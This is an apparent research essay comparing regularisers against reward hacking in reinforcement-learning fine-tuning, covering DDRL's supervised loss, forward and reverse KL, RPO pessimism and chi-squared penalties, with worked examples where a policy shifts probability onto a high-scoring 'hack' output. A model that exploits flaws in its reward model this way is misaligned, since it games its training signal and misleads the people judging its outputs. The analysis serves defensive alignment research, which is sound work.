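Ye and colleagues take only the reference model's finished images and add noise to them with the fixed recipe, rather than using the paths by which the model itself turns noise into images. This matters in practice because the same recipe works on any clean image, so the data can be real or generated.

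### Why the optimum is the tilted data distribution

The theorem has a short proof. Let $p^*$ be the data distribution tilted by the reward:

$$p^*(y) = p_{\text{data}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)-b}{\beta}\right).$$

The definition of $b$ makes these probabilities sum to one. Rearranging gives $\exp(-(r-b)/\beta) = p_{\text{data}}/p^*$, so the transformed reward of an output is $-p_{\text{data}}(y)/p^*(y)$. Now write $u(y) = \pi(y)/p^*(y)$ for the ratio of the policy's probability to the tilted one. Substituting both into the objective gives

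$$J_{\text{DDRL}}(\pi) = \sum_y p_{\text{data}}(y)\,\big[\log u(y) - u(y)\big] + \text{constant}.$$

For any $u > 0$, $\log u - u$ is at most −1, with equality only at $u = 1$. Each output's contribution is therefore largest when the policy assigns it the tilted probability. Since $p^*$ is a proper distribution, the policy can match it on every output at once, so $p^*$ is the optimum. The same argument applies to a diffusion model, with $y$ as a whole path, provided the network is flexible enough to represent the optimum.

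The constant $b$ has to make the tilted probabilities sum to one. Otherwise, the policy can't match all of them, and the best fit is some other distribution.

The theorem also describes only the end of training, and two objectives with the same optimum can differ greatly in how strongly they push the policy towards it. Suppose that at $\beta = 1$ the policy is an equal mixture of $p^*$ and the hack, so that it produces the hack 54% of the time instead of 9%. In units of $\beta$, this policy falls 0.67 short of the maximum of the KL-penalised objective, but only 0.20 short of the maximum of the DDRL objective. The DDRL shortfall is smaller because the formula above weights each output's contribution by its probability in the data, so the excess of the hack adds just 0.003. Nearly all of the DDRL shortfall comes from the good and ordinary outputs having become too rare. A training run that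 stops before the optimum could therefore end with more hacking under DDRL than under a KL penalty, even with $\lambda$ in place.

### What "unbiased" means

Ye and colleagues use "unbiased" mainly to mean that DDRL has the intended optimum. The plain forward KL is biased in this sense, because adding it to an unchanged reward gives a different optimal distribution.

The supervised loss is also unbiased in the usual statistical sense. It averages over fixed data, so the policy's parameters affect the loss on each item but not which items appear. The gradient from a random batch is therefore correct on average, and computing it requires neither the reference model's probabilities nor reweighting old samples. A KL penalty averages over the policy's own outputs, so naively differentiating the k1 and k3 estimators gives the wrong gradient. If the developer reuses a small dataset many times, however,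 the supervised gradient is unbiased for that dataset but not for the wider population of images it came from.

Neither property corrects errors in the reward. If the proxy reward is the true reward plus an error, each output's probability at the optimum is multiplied by $\exp(\text{error}/\beta)$ before rescaling, which makes outputs that the reward model overrates too common. A perfect gradient estimate only leads the policy to this flawed optimum more reliably.

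When the reference model generated the data, $p_{\text{data}}$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so DDRL has the same optimum as a KL penalty. In the three-output example at $\beta = 0.5$, both assign the hack a probability of 88%. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect less hacking from DDRL with synthetic data. Any improvement has to come from how training proceeds or from a difference between the algorithm and the theory.

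Using real data can change the optimum. If the reference model overestimates the hack's probability a thousandfold, as in the previous section's example, tilting the data distribution instead of the reference model cuts the hack's probability at the optimum from 88% to less than 1% at $\beta = 0.5$. This is the best theoretical argument for DDRL, since using real data removes the reference model's mistakes from the calculation. However, it requires a dataset that people would be happy for the policy to imitate.

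### The algorithm in practice

In each iteration, the training program draws a prompt and a real or synthetic item from the dataset. The policy generates a group of outputs for the prompt, eight in the video runs, and the reward model scores them. The program converts each score into a GRPO advantage and divides it by $\beta$. At each of several denoising steps, it adds noise to the dataset item and measures the policy's error in predicting that noise. The loss is this error minus the scaled advantage times the log-probability of the policy's own denoising step. Lowering the loss improves the policy's denoising of the dataset item and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The program sums the gradients and updates the model.

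This procedure omits the function $\lambda$ to keep reward scales consistent and comparable during training, according to the method's NVIDIA project page. It also replaces $b$ with the group's mean reward, divides by the standard deviation as GRPO does, and drops the weights $w_t$ for stability.

Two numerical problems are good reasons to avoid $\lambda$. Ye and colleagues trained their video models with $\beta = 0.01$, where a single output that scores 0.1 below $b$ has a transformed reward of about −22,000 and would outweigh the rest of the batch. The constant $b$ is also hard to estimate. In the three-output example at $\beta = 0.5$, the hack contributes 22.0 of the 24.9 in the average that defines $b$, but it appears only once in a thousand samples, so a group of eight samples from the reference model would miss it more than 99% of the time.

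Missing the hack when estimating $b$ would help here. If the developer estimated $b$ from good and ordinary outputs alone and kept $\lambda$ the same, the optimum would give the hack only about 4% and the good output 72%, compared with 88% and 9% under the correct $b$. With the lower $b$, the good output already looks excellent, and the ceiling on $\lambda$ then leaves the hack little advantage over it. This is a lucky result of using the wrong constant, and the theorem doesn't cover it, but it shows how strongly $\lambda$ can restrain a hack.

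Dropping the weights $w_t$ is less serious. The best noise prediction at each step doesn't depend on that step's weight, so a sufficiently flexible network trained on the loss alone would still learn the data distribution. But the loss no longer equals a KL divergence up to a constant, so $\beta$ no longer has the same units as in a KL penalty. Ye and colleagues used $\beta = 0.01$ for both methods in their main video comparison, but this doesn't imply that both methods regularised equally strongly.

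Without $\lambda$, the reward enters the objective linearly, and subtracting the group mean does not change the optimum. The objective is then an ordinary reward plus a forward KL to the data, apart from the rescaling by the standard deviation and the changed step weights. This is the simple replacement that Ye and colleagues had rejected for having the wrong optimum.

### The optimum of a linear reward with a forward KL

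They cite another paper for the correct optimum in this case, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. To derive it, maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{r(y)}{\beta} + \sum_y p_{\text{data}}(y)\log \pi(y)$$

over policies whose probabilities sum to one. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one output to another can't help, so the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ must be the same number $\mu$ for every output:

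$$\frac{r(y)}{\beta} + \frac{p_{\text{data}}(y)}{\pi(y)} = \mu \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \pi(y) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(y)}{\mu - r(y)/\beta}.$$

The number $\mu$ must make the probabilities sum to one, and it must be larger than the highest value of $r/\beta$ so that they are all positive. It has no general formula but is easy to find numerically.

In this distribution, an output's reward reduces its denominator. If one output scores much higher than the rest, $\mu$ can be just above that output's $r/\beta$, which makes its denominator tiny and its probability large. The formula gives the following results for the three-output example.

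| | Good | Ordinary | Hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.30 | 0.699 | 0.001 |
| Tilted distribution, $\beta = 2$ | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| Linear reward with forward KL, $\beta = 2$ | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Tilted distribution, $\beta = 1$ | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| Linear reward with forward KL, $\beta = 1$ | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| Tilted distribution, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| Linear reward with forward KL, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.89 |

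These figures ignore the division by the standard deviation. The hack spreads the scores out, so the division shrinks the advantages. With the division included and very large groups, training at $\beta = 1$ would settle with the hack at about 50%, compared with about 5% for a KL penalty with the same normalised rewards.

The comparison is fairer at the same mean proxy reward than at the same $\beta$. The KL penalty at $\beta = 1$ reaches a mean of 0.94, with the hack at 9% and the good output at 49%. The linear reward with a forward KL reaches the same mean at a $\beta$ of about 4.1, with the hack at 13% and the good output at 30%. The gap is smaller than in the table, but the forward KL still gives more of the hack and less of the good output.

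The forward KL term does little to favour good outputs over ordinary ones while a hack is available. The KL penalty's optimum multiplies the odds of good against ordinary outputs by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$. The forward KL's optimum multiplies them by only 1.25, because $\mu$ has to stay above the hack's score, and the difference between an ordinary output's score of 0 and a good output's score of 1 is small relative to $\mu$. More of the increase in proxy reward therefore comes from the hack than under the KL penalty.

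The hack's rarity also hardly matters under a forward KL. If its probability in the data is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the tilted distribution at $\beta = 1$ gives it about 0.01%, but the linear reward with a forward KL still gives it 79%, since $\mu$ only has to move a little closer to the hack's score. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the forward KL optimum can even include outputs that the reference model never produces, if they have the highest reward, whereas a KL penalty rules them out.

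This undermines the best theoretical argument for using real data, which is that it corrects the reference model's overestimate of the hack. The correction helps only if the optimum is the tilted distribution. With the linear reward, the hack gets about 89% of the probability at $\beta = 0.5$ with or without the correction.

### Why "mode-covering" is misleading here

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the forward KL's reputation for preserving variety comes from a different setting, so a forward KL term may not stop a policy from collapsing onto a single hack. The usual demonstration fits a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. The bell curve can't match both, so minimising the forward KL spreads it across them, while minimising the reverse KL puts it on one. A model flexible enough to match both peaks will do so under either divergence.

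In reinforcement learning, the direction of the KL instead changes the distribution that training aims for, and the shape of that distribution depends mostly on $\beta$, the rewards and the reference probabilities. In the simulations in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, both directions gave policies that covered all the high-reward outputs at some values of $\beta$ but not at others. The paper also proves that the gradient of a linear reward with a forward KL isn't the gradient of a forward KL towards any fixed target, because the reward term averages over outputs from the changing policy. Its 2026 conference version therefore warns against applying intuitions about the forward KL to this objective.

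The reputation is partly deserved. A forward KL is infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any output in the data, so every output in the data keeps some probability. At $\beta = 0.1$ in the three-output example, the KL penalty's optimum produces the good output about once in $10^{15}$ samples. The forward KL's optimum produces the good output about 0.75% of the time, the ordinary output 1.4% of the time, and the hack the other 98%. Mode-covering therefore helps against forgetting, but it doesn't prevent the policy from adopting new outputs such as the hack.

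Varied outputs can also hurt performance. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* compared forward and reverse KL while training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and found that reverse KL worked better. The paper suggests that forward KL kept the model's outputs more varied than is useful for mathematics. The experiment measured accuracy, not reward hacking.

The theory of learning from comparisons slightly favours the reverse KL too. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* derives the same optimum for the forward KL and bounds how far a policy falls short of it when the reward model has learned from $n$ comparisons. This bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, more slowly than the $1/n$ bound for the reverse KL. But each shortfall is relative to the best policy under its own objective, and for the loss of true reward alone, both bounds shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$.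 The bounds are also only upper limits, so a better proof might close the gap between $1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/n$.

### How little junk costs

The main objection to a forward KL as a guard is that it doesn't measure how bad a policy's outputs are when they fall outside the data, and this holds whatever the exact form of the optimum. Suppose a policy reproduces the data perfectly half of the time and produces junk the other half. Every output in the data is then half as likely as it should be, so the forward KL is $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural). The figure is the same whether the junk is slightly blurred images or pure static, because a forward KL averages only over the data.

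A reverse KL does. If the reference model gives the junk a probability of one in a million, the same policy has a reverse KL of about 6.2 nats:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{0.5}{10^{-6}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\tfrac{1}{2} \approx 6.56 - 0.35 = 6.2.$$

Other proportions of junk show the same pattern.

| Share of junk | Forward KL | Reverse KL, junk at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.06 |
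| 50% | 0.69 | 6.2 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 12.1 |

With a linear reward, moving a small fraction $f$ of the policy's probability to junk that never appears in the data raises the forward KL by about $f$, and so raises the weighted term by about $\beta f$. The expected reward rises by $f$ times the difference between the junk's reward and the policy's average. The junk is therefore worthwhile whenever that difference exceeds $\beta$, however unlike the data it is. In the three-output example, the hack becomes worthwhile once $\beta$ falls below about 4.7, whereas under the KL penalty it doesn't overtake the good output until $\beta$ is about 0.7.

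The full DDRL objective avoids this problem because the function $\lambda$ limits how much the objective can gain from a high score, not because its forward KL is any stricter. The limit is just low enough that, at the optimum, putting probability on junk absent from the data never improves the objective. The objective therefore loses this protection if $\lambda$ is removed.

Ye and colleagues could answer that the one-in-a-million figure assumes a reliable reference model, which they doubt. But the half-junk policy's reverse KL falls below $\log 2$ only if the reference model itself produces the junk more than about 7% of the time, and a developer would notice a model that bad before any reinforcement learning began. A more promising answer is that a diffusion model's KL penalty usually has an incomplete gradient, which omits each denoising step's effect on later ones. However, this supports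 fixing the gradient as much as it supports switching to a supervised loss.

### The effect of shared weights

All of these calculations assume that training can adjust the probability of each output independently, subject only to the total being one. A neural network uses the same weights for every output, so a step that makes one output more likely also changes the others. For a small step of size $\eta$ on a data item $y$, the change in the log-probability of some junk output $y'$ is approximately

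$$\Delta \log \pi(y') \approx \eta\,\nabla\log\pi(y') \cdot \nabla\log\pi(y).$$

If the two gradients oppose each other, training on the data suppresses the junk. The supervised loss could then be a much stronger guard than the $\log 2$ figure suggests.

This is quite plausible for some hacks. The noise textures in the KL-penalised videos are a failure to remove the last traces of noise. The same weights have to remove those traces from real videos, so the supervised loss should correct them directly. It is less obvious for the large captions on plain backgrounds, because such an image can be free of noise, and a network could be excellent at removing noise from detailed photographs while still tending to generate plain backgrounds. This tendency would increase the supervised loss mainly at the noisiest steps, where little of the original image is visible and the network has to determine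 the layout.

Ye and colleagues support the idea with an observation that when a trained model's denoising loss on data had risen by more than 10%, its outputs were mostly hacked. An ideal half-junk policy would probably not cause such a rise. It could still recognise a real video with only a little noise and denoise it properly, so its loss would increase only at the noisiest steps. A 10% rise therefore suggests that hacking had damaged the network's handling of real videos more generally. But the supervised loss is a good guard only if hacking reliably raises it. The observation is informal and doesn't show this, since other hacked models may have had no large rise.

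Experiments on language models give clearer evidence that training on one output changes the probability of others, but they also show that this effect can be harmful. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studied training on fixed sets of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. The two kinds of solution share many intermediate steps and symbols, so their gradients are similar. Making the incorrect solutions less likely also made the correct ones less likely, and in some long runs accuracy collapsed. The interference was much weaker for film reviews and chat responses.

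By the same logic, a supervised loss could make a hack more likely if the hack resembles the data. Clear lettering on signs is common in real photographs, and training on such photographs might well strengthen the features that a text-recognition reward responds to. The supervised loss probably discourages some hacks and encourages others.

To measure this directly, researchers could take a model that has already learned a hack and save some of its hacked outputs, along with other outputs that people like but that are also absent from the dataset. They would then train for a few steps on the supervised loss alone and track the probability of both sets. If outputs were independent, both sets would lose probability at the same rate, only because probability moves to the data. If shared weights suppress hacks in particular, the probability of the hacked outputs should fall faster.

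Another test is to vary model size. If the supervised loss works because of shared weights, it should prevent less hacking as capacity grows, since a larger network, or a larger set of trainable weights, has more room to learn a hack without getting worse at denoising the data. Researchers could also restore $\lambda$, at a $\beta$ large enough to keep it numerically stable, and compare runs with and without it at the same proxy reward. If there were much less hacking with $\lambda$, the shared weights had not made up for its absence.

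## Theory: the supervised loss as caution about an uncertain reward model

The calculations so far treat the reward model as fixed, and under that assumption a supervised loss looks like a weak guard against reward hacking. The argument for it is stronger when the reward is learned from a limited number of human comparisons. Many reward functions fit the same comparisons about equally well but disagree about outputs that no annotator saw. Ordinary training keeps whichever one fits slightly best, and a policy can then exploit outputs that this function overrates.

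*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu et al., 2024) derives a supervised loss from this uncertainty. Its method, Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), learns from a fixed set of comparisons and applies the supervised loss to good responses. Under certain assumptions, adding this loss is equivalent to judging each policy by an unfavourable reward function that still fits the data.

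### Judging a policy by an unfavourable reward

Researchers who study learning from fixed data call this principle pessimism: where the data leave a policy's reward uncertain, assume that it is low. RPO applies it through the objective

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r}\;\Big\{\eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big) + L(r)\Big\},$$

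averaged over prompts. Here $L(r)$ is the Bradley–Terry loss on the comparisons, and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is a baseline policy, such as the distribution of responses that annotators preferred. For each policy, the inner minimum finds a reward function that fits the comparisons well but gives the policy a low score relative to the baseline. The outer maximum then picks the policy that does best under this treatment. A larger $\eta$ makes the method more pessimistic, because the reward function can fit the comparisons less closely in order to lower the policy's score.

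The objective needs a baseline because comparisons determine only differences in reward. Without one, the minimisation could lower every score by the same amount, which would not help distinguish better policies from worse ones.

### Direct preference optimisation

Solving this problem directly would require finding a new worst-case reward function for every candidate policy. Liu and colleagues avoid this with a technique from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 to learn from comparisons without a separate reward model.

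DPO starts from the reward-tilted distribution, the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. Writing $\pi_r$ for the optimum under reward $r$ and rearranging its formula gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z_r(x).$$

Every policy is therefore the optimum for some reward function, and its probabilities reveal that function up to a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only differences. Substituting the formula into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss,

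$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right],$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. Minimising it fits a reward function and finds its optimal policy in one step, without generating any new responses.

### From the worst-case reward to a supervised loss

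The derivation of RPO begins by swapping the maximum and the minimum, so that the problem becomes choosing a reward function first and then the best policy for it. For a given reward function, the best policy is the tilted distribution $\pi_r$, and the penalised reward it achieves is $\beta\log Z_r(x)$. This leaves

$$\min_r\;\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\beta\log Z_r(x) - r(x,y)\big] + L(r)\Big\}.$$

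Now replace $r$ by its formula in terms of $\pi_r$. The two $\beta\log Z_r$ terms cancel, and the bracket becomes $-\beta\log\pi_r(y\mid x) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The reference model's term is constant during training. The loss $L(r)$ turns into the DPO loss, so the whole problem is

$$\min_{\pi}\;\Big\{\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] + L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)\Big\}.$$

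The first term is an ordinary supervised loss on baseline responses. It comes from the requirement that the reward function give the policy little advantage over the baseline. A reward function best meets this requirement when its optimal policy behaves much like the baseline.

RPO still includes the KL penalty, which connects each reward function to a policy, and the penalty's $\beta$ appears in both terms. RPO therefore supports using a supervised loss together with a KL penalty rather than replacing one with the other.

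### A response that nobody compared

Liu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with three responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model produces them with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The dataset contains a single comparison, in which the annotator preferred a to b.

For this dataset the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (\pi(b)/\pi(a))^\beta)$. It reaches its minimum of zero whenever $\pi(b) = 0$ and $\pi(a) > 0$, regardless of how the probability is split between $a$ and $c$. A policy that produces $a$ and $c$ half the time each is therefore optimal, even though $c$ is the worst response and its probability has risen fivefold. A supervised loss on the preferred response adds $-\eta\beta\log\pi(a)$ to the objective, and the only optimum is then to produce $a$ every time.

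The DPO loss permits this outcome, but training doesn't necessarily produce it. If a program stores a separate adjustable score for each response and starts from the reference model, each DPO step raises a's score, lowers b's by the same amount and leaves c's unchanged. The probability of c then falls towards zero even without a supervised loss. Response c can become more likely only if the responses share weights, as they do in a language model.

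The choice of baseline also affects responses that appear in no comparison. In the example, suppose the supervised loss uses samples from the reference model instead of preferred responses. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of $\pi(a)$ to $\pi(b)$, so only the supervised loss determines the probability of c, and the optimum leaves it at 0.1. More generally, if the policy can set each probability independently, a response that appears in no comparison ends up with its baseline probability, whatever the values of $\beta$ and $\eta$. With preferred responses as the baseline, that probability is zero, so the policy could never produce a response that isn't in the dataset. Real models can produce new responses only because they generalise from one response to another.

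The supervised loss also copies the annotator's mistakes. If a and b have true rewards of 1 and 0.5, the Bradley–Terry model gives a 38% chance that the annotator prefers b, in which case RPO would produce b every time.

### What β can and cannot change

Liu and colleagues argue that the KL penalty inside DPO isn't enough because $\beta$ only rescales each example's gradient, while the supervised loss changes its direction. For a single comparison this is right. Let $m$ be the margin, the amount by which the log-ratio of policy to reference probability is higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one. Gradient descent then moves the parameters along

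$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_c\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_r\mid x)\big),$$

and $\beta$ affects only the number in front of the bracket.

Over a whole dataset, however, $\beta$ does change the direction, because it changes how much each comparison counts. A comparison with a margin of 0 gets about 1.9 times the weight of one with a margin of 10 at $\beta = 0.1$, but 11,000 times the weight at $\beta = 1$. $\beta$ also affects where training ends. If annotators prefer one response to another 70% of the time, the DPO optimum multiplies the reference model's odds between them by 2.3 at $\beta = 1$ and by nearly 4,800 at $\beta = 0.1$.

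For any value of $\beta$, the DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the compared responses. If the policy halves the probability of both responses in a pair, the loss stays the same, and the lost probability can go to responses outside the dataset. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) constructs an example in which DPO makes every response in the dataset less likely than it was under the reference model. The supervised loss opposes this because it rises when the preferred response becomes less likely. When Liu and colleagues trained language models, preferred responses kept a higher probability under RPO than under DPO.

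### The guarantee

The main theorem compares RPO's policy $\hat\pi$ with any competing policy $\pi$ that the data cover. Write $\bar r(\pi)$ for a policy's mean true reward and $N$ for the number of comparisons. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\bar r(\pi) - \bar r(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{6}\,(1+e^{R})^2\,(C_\pi^2+1)\,\sqrt{\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)} + 4\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}{4\sqrt{N}}.$$

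All rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and $\mathcal{N}$ measures how many meaningfully different reward functions the model can represent. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. The theorem sets both $\eta$ and $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, apart from a slowly varying factor. The weight on the supervised loss, $\eta\beta$, therefore falls roughly as $1/N$, and the method becomes less cautious as the number of comparisons grows.

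The coverage coefficient $C_\pi$ compares a candidate reward function's errors in predicting the difference in reward between two responses. It is the largest possible ratio, across candidate reward functions, of the average error when one response comes from $\pi$ and the other from the baseline to the root-mean-square error on the dataset's pairs. If $C_\pi$ is small, any reward function that is accurate on the dataset is also accurate about $\pi$. If the dataset contains nothing like $\pi$'s responses, $C_\pi$ can be enormous, and the theorem then gives no useful guarantee of matching $\pi$.

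This form of guarantee is sensible for fixed data because it requires the data to cover only the policy one hopes to match, not every policy that training might reach. So the dataset needn't contain examples of every possible hack.

The bound contains the factor $(1+e^R)^2$, which is about 22,000 when $R = 5$. Even if the coverage coefficient and the complexity factor $\sqrt{\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}$ are both 1 and the KL term is negligible, guaranteeing a shortfall below 0.5 would take about three billion comparisons, whereas one of the datasets that Liu and colleagues used has about 60,000 prompts. Huang and colleagues regard the exponential factor as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. Under this model, annotators choose a response that leads by 5 points 99.3% of the time and one that leads by 6 points 99.8% of the time, so their choices give little information about the size of a large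 lead. The theorem is evidence that the method has the right structure, but it can't provide a useful guarantee for a real training run.

### Reward classes without averages

Swapping the maximum and the minimum also requires the set of available reward functions to be "convex-like". This holds if the average of any two reward functions in the set also belongs to it, as it does for linear functions of fixed features. But a neural network generally can't represent exactly the average of the outputs of two other networks of the same size.

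Huang and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic for language models and prove that a DPO loss plus a supervised loss can fail without it. Their example has four responses. One is safe, with a reward of 0.5 and a reference probability of 0.5. Another is common and has a reward of 0. The other two are rare, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. The only two candidate reward functions disagree about which rare response has the reward of 1.

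Suppose each of the two rare responses has a reference probability of 0.0005. About one in seven datasets of 1,000 comparisons will contain neither. Both reward functions fit such a dataset equally well, and training may pick the wrong one. At $\beta = 0.05$, the policy that DPO learns from the wrong function produces the bad rare response 96% of the time.

The supervised loss can't distinguish between the two candidate policies, because they differ only in which rare response they favour. They have the same loss on samples from the reference model, and also on the preferred responses in a dataset that contains neither rare response. If the average of the two reward functions were available, it would give both rare responses a reward of 0.5. RPO would select this average because its optimal policy gains less over the baseline, and that policy would give the bad response a probability of only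 0.1%. A large network can probably approximate such averages over a limited set of responses, so the failure may be milder in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover approximations.

### Pessimism without a KL penalty

In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) object to the KL penalty that RPO retains, arguing that choosing an unfavourable reward function is already cautious enough and that the penalty excludes good policies far from the reference model. Their method, PET, fine-tunes the reward model. It repeatedly samples several responses to a prompt, takes the highest-scoring one, and lowers its score relative to a reference policy's responses while still fitting the comparisons.

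Their theorem gives nearly the same bound as RPO's but without the KL term, and it covers only policies that pick the best of several samples. With $R = 5$ and the other values as before, removing a KL of 100 nats improves the RPO bound by less than 1%.

The experiment is more persuasive. Xu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise text and had a larger language model compare its summaries with human ones. Without a KL penalty, the policy trained on an ordinary reward model won 7.2% of comparisons, while the one trained on the pessimistic reward model won 40.8%, at a KL of 114 nats. Adding a KL penalty to the pessimistic reward cut the win rate to 36.0%. But an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty reached 40.2%, so pessimism worked about as well as the penalty here, but not clearly better.

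### A frozen reward model

RPO's argument depends on the reward function changing during training. The policy's probabilities define the reward, so when the supervised loss makes an unseen response less likely, it also lowers that response's implied reward. In DDRL and most other reinforcement learning against a reward model, a separate frozen network produces the scores, so a supervised loss on the policy can't lower a hack's score. The calculation also doesn't use a worst-case reward function.

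The objective is then just a linear reward with a forward KL, so Liu and colleagues' theorem can't justify the supervised loss in DDRL, even though the added term looks the same. To get this kind of caution, a developer would have to make the reward model pessimistic, as Xu and colleagues do.

The theory is also about offline learning, in which nobody can check what the new policy produces. Developers who can collect fresh comparisons during training can reduce the uncertainty directly, though Huang and colleagues note that this is costly and often impractical.

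### A chi-squared penalty

Huang and colleagues propose a stricter penalty instead of a supervised loss. The chi-squared divergence is

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-1\right)^{2}\right] = \frac{1}{2}\left(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]-1\right).$$

The reverse KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio over the policy's outputs, while the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself. An output that has become 1,000 times more likely adds 6.9 times its probability to the KL average and 1,000 times its probability to the chi-squared average.

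The ratio is a natural quantity to penalise because it limits how much a reward model's errors can grow as the policy moves. If $e(y)$ is the error on output $y$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}|e(y)| = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,|e(y)|\right] \le \sqrt{1+2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e(y)^2]}.$$

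A reward model that is accurate on the reference model's outputs must therefore stay fairly accurate for any policy with a small chi-squared divergence from that model, but not necessarily for one with only a small KL divergence.

Chi-squared preference optimisation replaces $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in the DPO loss with $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}} + \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and clips extreme values. This corresponds to penalising both the chi-squared divergence and the KL divergence. At the optimum, an output can be at most about $1 + R/\beta$ times as likely as under the reference model, compared with $e^{R/\beta}$ times under a KL penalty alone.

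The difference is large in the example with the hack, whose reference probability is 0.001 and whose proxy reward is 5.

| Penalty | $\beta$ | Good | Ordinary | Hack | Mean proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.88 | 4.50 |
| Chi-squared plus KL | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| KL | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 1.15 |
| Chi-squared plus KL | 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 1.16 |

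In the last two rows, the penalties give nearly the same proxy reward, but the combined penalty puts less than a third as much probability on the hack and almost twice as much on the good output. It only delays the problem, though, as the hack's probability is about 40% at $\beta = 0.01$.

The theoretical bound again shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ and requires the data to cover only the competing policy, but it doesn't need the reward functions to be convex-like. In the four-response example at $\beta = 0.05$, the combined penalty holds the probability of the bad rare response to 0.5%, even with the wrong reward function. A KL penalty can also do fairly well there, giving a mean true reward of 0.47 at $\beta = 0.15$, against 0.50 for the safe response. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate example to show that DPO can fail at every $\beta$.

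Their guarantee still contains an exponential factor in $R$. The best $\beta$ depends on how well the data cover the policy developers hope to match, and developers don't know this coverage. Like the KL penalty, the combined penalty relies on the reference model's probabilities for rare outputs.

### Restricting the policy to supported tokens

A regulariser can also use the comparison data to identify where the reward model is likely to be reliable. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, train a model to predict the next token in the responses used to train the reward model. They call its distribution the behaviour policy, written $b$ here. A token is supported if the behaviour policy assigns it a positive probability given the preceding text.

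The method changes the value function $Q(s,w)$, which estimates the future reward from adding token $w$ to text $s$:

$$Q(s,w) = \begin{cases} r(s,w) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{w'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',w')\big] & \text{if } b(w\mid s) > 0,\\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ is the text after adding $w$, $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, and $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest possible value. Training therefore steers the policy away from unsupported tokens, whatever their reward model score. Once the policy uses only supported tokens, their values are the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Dai and colleagues prove that repeated updates then improve the policy until it is the best policy restricted to supported tokens.

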